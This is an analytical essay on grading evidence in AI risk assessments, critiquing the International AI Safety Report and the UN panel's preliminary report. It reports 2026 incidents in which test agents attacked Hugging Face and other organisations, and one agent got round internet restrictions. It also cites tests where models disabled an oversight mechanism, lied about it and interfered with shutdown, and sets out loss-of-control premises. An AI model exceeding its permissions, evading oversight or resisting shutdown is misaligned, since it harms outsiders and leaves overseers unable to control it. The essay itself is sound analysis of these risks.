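AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and in 2026 several of them acted outside their instructions. The largest known case began in an OpenAI test of hacking skills. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test attacked Hugging Face, an uninvolved company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and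 collaboration...* (August 2026) counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

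The UK's AI Security Institute tested for similar behaviour in a simulation. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra tests ran without OpenAI's filters against hacking, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

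The Hugging Face case doesn't fit neatly into one layer, because the agents were being tested when they attacked an outside company. It seems best to classify the case by where the effects occurred, which makes it an observation in use, with a note that OpenAI's customers weren't running the agents. Attribution is easier here than for jobs or suicides, because the logs record what the agents did.

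These cases show that agents can affect outsiders nobody meant to involve, that large numbers of agents can cooperate without permission, and that isolation can fail at a leading developer. They also show that a developer can take a week after an attack ends to identify its own agents as the likely source.

The Anthropic cases less clearly involve disobedience. The company described the tests as misconfigured, and a model that attacks a real organisation because of such an error may have been following its instructions. A report should separate these cases from those in which agents exceeded their instructions.

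A finding should count the 700 agents as one incident, because they took part in one test, shared messages and probably had much the same training. Their reasons are also less certain than their actions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, but that is an interpretation of logs and should be graded separately.

The British percentages do not apply to the released product, which has filters. Even as test results, they should be reported with the number of runs. A rate of 29.2% could mean 7 runs out of 24 or 292 out of 1,000, and the first would leave the true rate very uncertain. The difference between two models is also not enough to show a trend, though it is a good reason to test the next model.

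### From an incident to a catastrophe

In all these cases agents acted outside human direction, or at least outside what the developer intended, so part of the definition of loss of control applies. The rest of it does not, because people regained control. A claim about catastrophe therefore needs further premises:

| Premise | Evidence by October 2026 | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act outside their instructions and affect outsiders | The Hugging Face attack | Observed in use |
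| They continue when people try to stop them, and succeed | Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but none of the incidents above shows agents that people couldn't stop | Partly observed in tests |
| Their abilities grow faster than the safeguards | Researchers measure the growth in abilities but have no comparable measure for safeguards | Extrapolated |
| Companies and governments let them run things that many people depend on | More firms use agents, but future decisions are unknown | Extrapolated |
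| The damage spreads worldwide and people can't reverse it | None | Speculative |

The whole claim belongs in the same layer as its weakest premise, so it is currently speculative. Better evidence for the first premise can't change that, which is easy to forget when a dramatic incident draws attention to that premise.

People can agree about everything that happened in July and still differ widely on the probability that all five premises hold, because that also depends on the remaining rows. Suppose someone accepts the first premise as proven and gives each of the other four a 90% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. The probability that all five hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With 50% for each of the four it is about 6%, and with 20% it is 0.16%.

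These results apply only to this one route. A catastrophe could also happen without any agent breaking out, if people voluntarily handed over more and more decisions. A small product for one chain therefore doesn't show that the total risk is small. Nor does a large product show that the risk is high if it is based on guesses.

### Whether to publish a probability of extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability of extinction from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers use records of similar cases, but humanity has no record of earlier encounters with advanced AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physical laws, but nobody has such laws for AI and society. The/third way is personal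 judgment, but forecasters with good records earned them on events far more common than extinction.

Track records don't help much in judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance each, and none of them occurs. If the forecasts were correct, this would happen about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the true chance of each disaster was 0.01%, it would happen 99% of the time. The absence of disasters therefore does little to distinguish an accurate forecaster from one who overstates the risk a hundredfold.

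One objection is that governments make a judgment about probability even if they don't write it down. If they take no precautions, they are acting as if the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. That may work for cheap measures, but it doesn't settle what to do about expensive ones.

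Deciding how to treat AI risks that have not been observed is easier for a report than for a government. The IPCC's rules reserve probabilities for findings held with high confidence, and nobody can claim high confidence about these risks. A report that follows those rules would not assign them a probability, but it can still list survey estimates on a separate line.

Other critics object to the whole catastrophe narrative. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. One paper speculated that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of a catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that figures like this make their authors seem objective and turn them into "experts" on the future. They also complain that almost none of the papers discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, investment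 and politics. They think attention to distant dangers takes resources away from addressing present ones, including the power of the large technology companies.

The paper's complaint about missing conditions is a good reason to print the premises of every extrapolation. Other parts of its criticism are out of date or don't address the strongest version of the argument. Its literature search dates from September 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. It excludes blogs and books, where by its own account most of the debate takes place, so it may leave out the better arguments. Much of the paper is about claims that machines will become conscious, but loss of control doesn't require consciousness, and the attack on Hugging Face would have been the same whether or not the machines were conscious.

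In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously but still has sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor. She compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours even when they would be informative. Such rules slow everyone down, but they produce results that people with different starting assumptions can accept. She estimates that scientists reached a consensus on global warming about 80 years after Arrhenius's first estimate. She fears that if governments relaxed the link between policy and science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well.

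She worries that with AI the same slowness could get people killed. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slower. As the technology became more useful, such evidence became harder to collect. When her colleagues tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the design failed because programmers left the study or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

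She nonetheless thinks scientists have a chance of reaching a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards in time. People used to argue over whether anyone would build agents or connect them to the internet, and those questions now have answers. Rapid progress also gives researchers a lot to observe. She doesn't put a number on the chance, and her own example shows that more AI doesn't automatically mean more usable evidence. The summer's incidents partly support her view, because they gave researchers detailed logs of behaviour they had mostly only theorised about. But the incidents provide little evidence about whether the next step, agents that people can't stop, would leave time for study.

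At a UN event on 21 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the second, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. His distinction is similar to the one between the upper and lower layers. The event followed a public warning by Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a member of the UN panel and an executive at Google DeepMind, said "investing in fear is not that helpful". Google DeepMind has an interest in keeping people calm about AI, but Bengio, who doesn't share that interest, also objected to shouting because the other side can shout too.

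Bengio's distinction has no separate category for speculation, which is where Bareis and colleagues would put most of what he calls plausible extrapolation. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which premises have any evidence, and a report can examine each premise separately.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how to respond to AI risks before researchers have finished studying them. If they act early on weak evidence, they may burden people with rules that don't work or that address a danger that doesn't exist, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma.

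In statistics, a Type 1 error is a false alarm, and a Type 2 error is a real effect that researchers miss. Brysse and colleagues point out that scientific convention guards mainly against Type 1 errors. This makes sense for a journal, where a later study can find a missed effect, but less sense for a danger that people get only one chance to prevent.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. Judged by expected cost alone, the precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration (median 0.12%) would therefore reject it, and the concerned group (20%) would adopt it. If the precaution only halves the risk, the threshold rises to 2%. People who agree on a probability can still disagree about how to value future generations or how much freedom to give up for safety.

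No study can supply those values, so a report can't resolve the dilemma without recommending a policy. It can make the choice clearer by describing what each mistake would lead to, how long better evidence would take to collect, and whether a government could undo a measure that turned out to be unnecessary. It should include the harms of false alarms, because a report that lists only the dangers of waiting favors early action.

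Kopp and colleagues explain that coastal planners deal with similar ambiguity in steps. They start with measures they would hardly regret under any projection and agree in advance which observations would call for further measures. An AI report could list such observations and leave the choice of measures to governments. For example, it might list an agent continuing to run for a month after its developer has tried to shut it down.

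### A model finding for each layer

| Layer | Finding |
|---|---|
| Observed in use | In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company (high confidence; developer's report and METR's investigation). Anthropic reports that its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (medium confidence; developer's report). These cases do not show how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use. |
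| Observed in tests | In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3% (medium confidence; government test). The tests of Astra ran without OpenAI's filters against hacking and do not describe the released product. |
| Extrapolated | If developers give more capable agents longer tasks and wider access, and safeguards improve no faster than in 2026, agents will again harm outsiders (medium confidence). People may take longer to stop them than they did in 2026 (low confidence, inconclusive). Two years of wider use without a serious incident would count against both statements. Review by October 2027. |
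| Speculative | Some researchers argue that AI systems could permanently escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Others consider this implausible. The claim requires agents that people cannot stop and worldwide damage that they cannot reverse, and nobody has observed either. Researchers cannot say whether the probability is high or low (limited evidence, low agreement, no confidence level). |

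The first finding gets high confidence for the Hugging Face attack because the victim reported it separately and METR examined the agents' behaviour. The Anthropic cases stay at medium confidence under the rule for developers' reports. The two statements in the third finding need separate grades because repeated incidents wouldn't show that agents were becoming harder to stop.

All four findings belong together in the summary. If the fourth appeared only in a chapter, journalists who read only the summary could conclude that the experts had looked for a risk of catastrophe and found none, much as newspapers in 2007 mistook a range that excluded the ice for a lower forecast. If the summary included only the fourth, readers could not tell which part of the argument rests on events that have already happened.

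## How the existing AI assessments measure up

Two international reports already assess the risks of AI, but both leave readers to judge the strength of the evidence themselves. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February and draws on research published before December 2025. The United Nations panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, with figures up to May. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ten days later, so neither report covers that summer's agent incidents.

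The panel's report is a first attempt, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, said at the launch that its members had written the text in about a month and a half. Some of the report's faults are probably due to haste, but every government received it as evidence, so the wording matters.

The two reports are also less independent than they look. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir worked on both, as members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the February report. The panel cites the February report in at least six places, including for the claim that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Its reference list includes that report twice, under different numbers, so readers could mistake one source for two.

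### Five questions about each report

| Question | International AI Safety Report | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Do the authors grade their findings? | No. Words such as "likely" come without a probability | No, but a closing list names areas where the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions |
| Do they mark contested findings and give the rival views? | Usually | For economic forecasts and elections, but not for loss of control |
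| Can readers see the type of source? | Partly. An asterisk appears to mark company sources | Rarely |
| Do they separate observed effects, test results and extrapolations? | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Do they name what would settle a dispute? | Partly. They list missing data for each risk | Rarely. They list gaps, but not what would decide a dispute |

The panel's closing list of uncertain subjects is the nearest thing to a grade in either report. It includes productivity, jobs, biological misuse and the environment, but not loss of control. The panel calls the entries examples, so it isn't claiming certainty about everything else, but a reader who relied on the list would assume that loss of control is one of the better understood subjects. However, Bengio and colleagues write that there is "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" how the behaviour of today's systems would scale up to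 such a risk.

The existing AI assessments are strongest when they describe disputes. They cite research by people who find human extinction plausible and by people who don't, and trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The contributors' own disagreements may have helped. The senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, who opposes basing policy on extinction probabilities, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

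The panel explains the dispute about the economy better than any other. It cites one forecast that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in ten years and another that it will raise economic output by 5 to 7%. It also describes a full-automation scenario in which output grows about tenfold and wages fall sharply. It explains that forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how much new work will appear.

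But the same passage contains a serious error. In the main text, the median expert expects AI to contribute 1.2% a year to American productivity growth by 2030, while the footnote gives 1.2% as the whole growth rate. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution is only part of that.

The panel is also inconsistent about elections. It refers on one page to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes", but explains in a later box that some experts see AI interference in recent elections and others contest this. The box is the better version, but someone who quotes the earlier page won't know it exists.

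Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on some reference numbers to show where evidence comes from. In the 2025 edition, the asterisk marked a source published by an AI company, or a preprint with at least half of its authors from such companies, and the new edition appears to follow the same rule. Readers can see, for instance, that the figures on AI use by country come from Microsoft. The asterisk doesn't distinguish a journal article from a university preprint, or show who paid for a study.

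The UN panel's report has no such mark. In a box on hacking, the panel reports that an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, but cites no source. Readers can't tell whether the model's developer reported the discovery or somebody else checked it.

The two reports also describe laboratory tests differently. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. The instruction matters because few users would phrase a request that way. The panel writes that AI systems in laboratories "have been shown to violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down", but doesn't describe the test conditions. Elsewhere it describes deception as "increasingly observed in practice", citing only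 a 2024 survey article. It isn't clear whether ordinary users have encountered the behaviour.

The panel takes even less care with extrapolation. It sketches AI's future in stages, the last of which includes "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and an exponential acceleration. It assigns no probability to this path and describes no other. At the launch, Bengio said the report stressed uncertainty and that companies' progress could stall as early as the next month, although he saw no evidence that it had. The February report conveys this uncertainty better by including four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress.

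Each risk chapter in the February report describes gaps in the evidence, which at least gives researchers work to do towards settling disputes. The chapter on jobs explains that most studies rely on estimates of which occupations AI could affect, because data on who uses it are scarce. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues ask for more detailed accounts of how it could happen, but they don't name an observation that would change the mind of a sceptic or of someone who is already worried.

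When a journalist asked at the July launch how to improve the evidence, Ressa called for independent access to measure developers' systems, common standards for reporting energy and water use, and more capacity to do the measuring. These would help fill gaps, but she didn't connect them to any particular dispute.

### Three subjects, two wordings

| Subject | International AI Safety Report | UN preliminary report |
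|---|---|---|
| Jobs | "Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment", with "some signs" of falling demand for beginners | Research "does not allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects" |
| Biological misuse | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" that new models could help novices | AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold", but the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" |
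| Loss of control | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | The risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more independence |

The panel words its sentence on jobs cautiously but is less cautious elsewhere. It compares a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in AI-exposed occupations (an earlier result from Brynjolfsson and colleagues) with near-zero effects in Denmark, and calls the difference "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments".

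This assumes that AI caused the American decline, which nobody has established. It also compares a result for young workers with Danish results that aren't limited to the young. Bengio and colleagues cite an American study that, like the Danish one, found no effect on overall employment. So the contrast may come from the questions the researchers asked rather than the countries they studied. National institutions could still matter, but these two results don't show that they do.

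Bengio and colleagues treat overall employment and beginners' employment separately, which avoids this mistake. They also report smaller effects that are easier to trace. Four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study of freelance work found a 24% rise in demand for machine-learning programming. But when discussing the decline among beginners, they don't mention remote work or interest rates as rival explanations, though much of the research on those came out after their deadline.

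The two reports even differ on why economists disagree. Bengio and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people can, and Bengio said much the same at the launch. But a footnote in the panel's report describes a survey in which economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, even when they assumed the same technical progress.

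Both explanations could be right, since the survey's estimates are for 2030 and the other explanation concerns the long run. But a government that funds research would want to know which matters more. Better forecasts of AI progress would bring economists closer together if they disagree about the technology, but if they disagree about labour markets, somebody has to study firms and workers.

The February report describes the precautions against biological misuse that developers took in 2025, when they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to assess how much material obstacles still hinder novices. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the same uncertainty in its summary for lawyers.

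The panel goes further, writing that "studies show" AI lowers the expertise people need to develop and use engineered biological agents, but the sentence has no citation. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published five months earlier, found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit. The panel may have had written tests in mind, but it should have said so. The second half of the sentence, where the panel concedes that researchers poorly understand the extent of the risk, is better supported.

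The reports differ most on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They list seven abilities that could contribute to it, such as evading oversight and copying itself to other computers. They add that a system would also need to have a tendency to use its abilities harmfully and be in a position to do so. The panel does not define loss of control, and it leaves out the experts who consider such scenarios implausible, although Bengio's other report had cited them five months earlier.

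The weakness of the February text is its age. It states that models that undermine oversight "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". But in July OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company, and OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to work out that the agents were probably its own. The broader claim, that current systems can't cause an irreversible loss of control, may still be true. But the text gives no indication of how long its findings will hold, so a reader in October has to guess which ones still do.

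### What the agreement rule filters out

Ressa said at the launch that 40 scientists who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. She said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that everything in the report had met that standard. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on".

The panel sets a lower standard in its printed disclaimer, where it claims only a broad consensus. It describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

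Ressa's rule makes sense for deciding what to assert, since a panel should want strong evidence before it states as fact something that competent people reject. But using the rule to decide what to include works against a mandate to document disagreements, because the questions that divide the members most are the hardest to get into the report. A disputed claim may be left out or worded too vaguely for anyone to object to.

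She also described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning that the true picture is at least this worrying. That doesn't follow, because requiring broad agreement excludes reassuring views as well as alarming ones. Suppose 30 members think loss of control is likely enough to plan for and ten think it implausible. Neither view gets broad agreement, so both are left out. Both groups can still accept the sentence that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking", which does appear in the report. Many readers will take it as a warning, and in this example they wouldn't learn that ten members think loss of control is implausible.

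These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the panel can check what happened, because it has published neither its drafts nor its members' objections. The sceptics may be missing only for lack of time or space. The panel did print economic forecasts that contradict each other, so its rule doesn't exclude every dispute. Its members may find it easier to agree on a range of published numbers than on how to describe a colleague's fears.

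The February report avoids the problem because nobody has to endorse all of it. Although Bengio takes responsibility for the whole report, its disclaimer says the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including him. His team could therefore print two incompatible positions side by side. But the introduction mentions that contributors "differ on some points" without saying which.

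### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what to study. In April 2025 more than 100 of them, from 11 countries including the United States and China, met in Singapore. They came from universities, government institutes and competing AI companies. The organisers, who again included Bengio, published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* the following month.

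The document sorts research into three areas. Assessment covers ways to measure what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Development covers building systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Control covers monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong. The document also identifies topics on which rival companies and countries have reason to cooperate.

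It doesn't estimate how large the risks are, which is probably why so many people could support it. People who expect a catastrophe want better tests to prove the danger, and people who doubt it think the same tests will show that the fear is exaggerated, so both can agree to run them without conceding anything.

This kind of consensus is also easy to reach, because a list of priorities can keep growing until it has something for everyone, and people who attend a conference on AI safety already think the subject deserves research. The word "consensus" in the title could mislead a journalist into reporting that scientists had agreed on the danger. The list is most useful as a starting point for an assessment. A team writing one could take its questions from the list before reading the literature, then report an answer, a dispute or a gap for each.

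### Too alarming and too timid

Ireland's representative complained that one of the two reports was alarmist. Tucker and colleagues made the same complaint about the other and also wanted more depth on existing harms.

The panel does cover existing harms. It reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into insecticides. The complaint about depth is harder to rebut, because these passages mostly list results, with little about how reliable each is or whether other studies disagree.

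The February report is more open to the criticism because it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio replies in the foreword that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the narrower report complements the UN panel's. This is a reasonable division of work, but it depends on the panel covering the other subjects in the depth that Tucker and colleagues found missing.

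Speaking for himself at the launch, Bengio said he was agnostic about predictions that AI could match the best human researchers within about two years. He added that his role was to warn that it could happen and that nobody was ready. An individual scientist is entitled to give that warning, but because Bengio chairs both assessments, critics will suspect that he started from the warning. The best answer to them would be a printed account of the opposing view.

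Others wanted the panel to go further. An AFP reporter said that 30 years ago the IPCC had also focused on explaining the science and "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. The reporter asked whether the lack of recommendations limits the UN panel too. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before their release.

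Bengio replied that the panel deals with truth and governments deal with preferences, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. He said recommendations belonged in the Global Dialogue, a separate UN meeting where governments negotiate. Ressa added that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it prescribed nothing.

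This is the principle von Storch defends, but the panel doesn't keep to it. The panel writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It says the most urgent change in governance is to shift from moderating content to regulating the design of platforms, and it describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for talks between developers, governments and scientists. Any of these may be good policy, but they depend on values as well as evidence, and the panel doesn't explain which values it assumed.

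Bengio and colleagues come closer to following their own rule. In a passage for policymakers, they write that keeping AI out of critical systems may reduce its benefits, while broad use may increase the risk if safeguards prove inadequate, and they leave the choice to the reader.

### What each report would have to change

The International AI Safety Report needs additions more than a new design. Each chapter already has a list of key findings and a passage on evidence gaps. The report could give a confidence grade beside each key finding, and add "unresolved" or "inconclusive" where the grade is low. It could also replace its asterisk with a set of marks that also identifies preprints and government tests. Statements about what current systems can or can't do need the date of the evidence and an expiry date. The passage on gaps should also name, for each dispute, a result that would change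 one side's view. This is the hardest of these changes, because somebody would have to ask both sides.

The most important change for the UN panel is to replace its agreement rule with BACC's, which requires authors to agree only on a fair description of a dispute. A member who rejects a finding could then ask for a sentence explaining the objection, with sources, instead of negotiating until the finding is dropped. The panel should publish this procedure before it drafts the next report.

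It should also define loss of control and cite the experts who doubt it, separate laboratory results from real-world events, and remove the recommendations. One editor should check that the panel doesn't state a claim confidently on one page and doubtfully on another. In the summary, for instance, over 60% of jobs in 2018 are of types that have appeared since 1945. In the chapter, the figure is roughly 60% since 1940 and applies only to the United States.

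Most of this would lengthen the text by very little. The passage on young Americans and Denmark could read:

Employment of young Americans in AI-exposed occupations has fallen relative to employment in less exposed ones, but researchers have not established how much of the decline AI caused. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The studies addressed different questions, and researchers do not know whether national institutions explain their different results (low confidence, inconclusive).

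According to the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. If the panel keeps to the pace of its first report, it has time to agree on how to handle disagreements before it starts writing.
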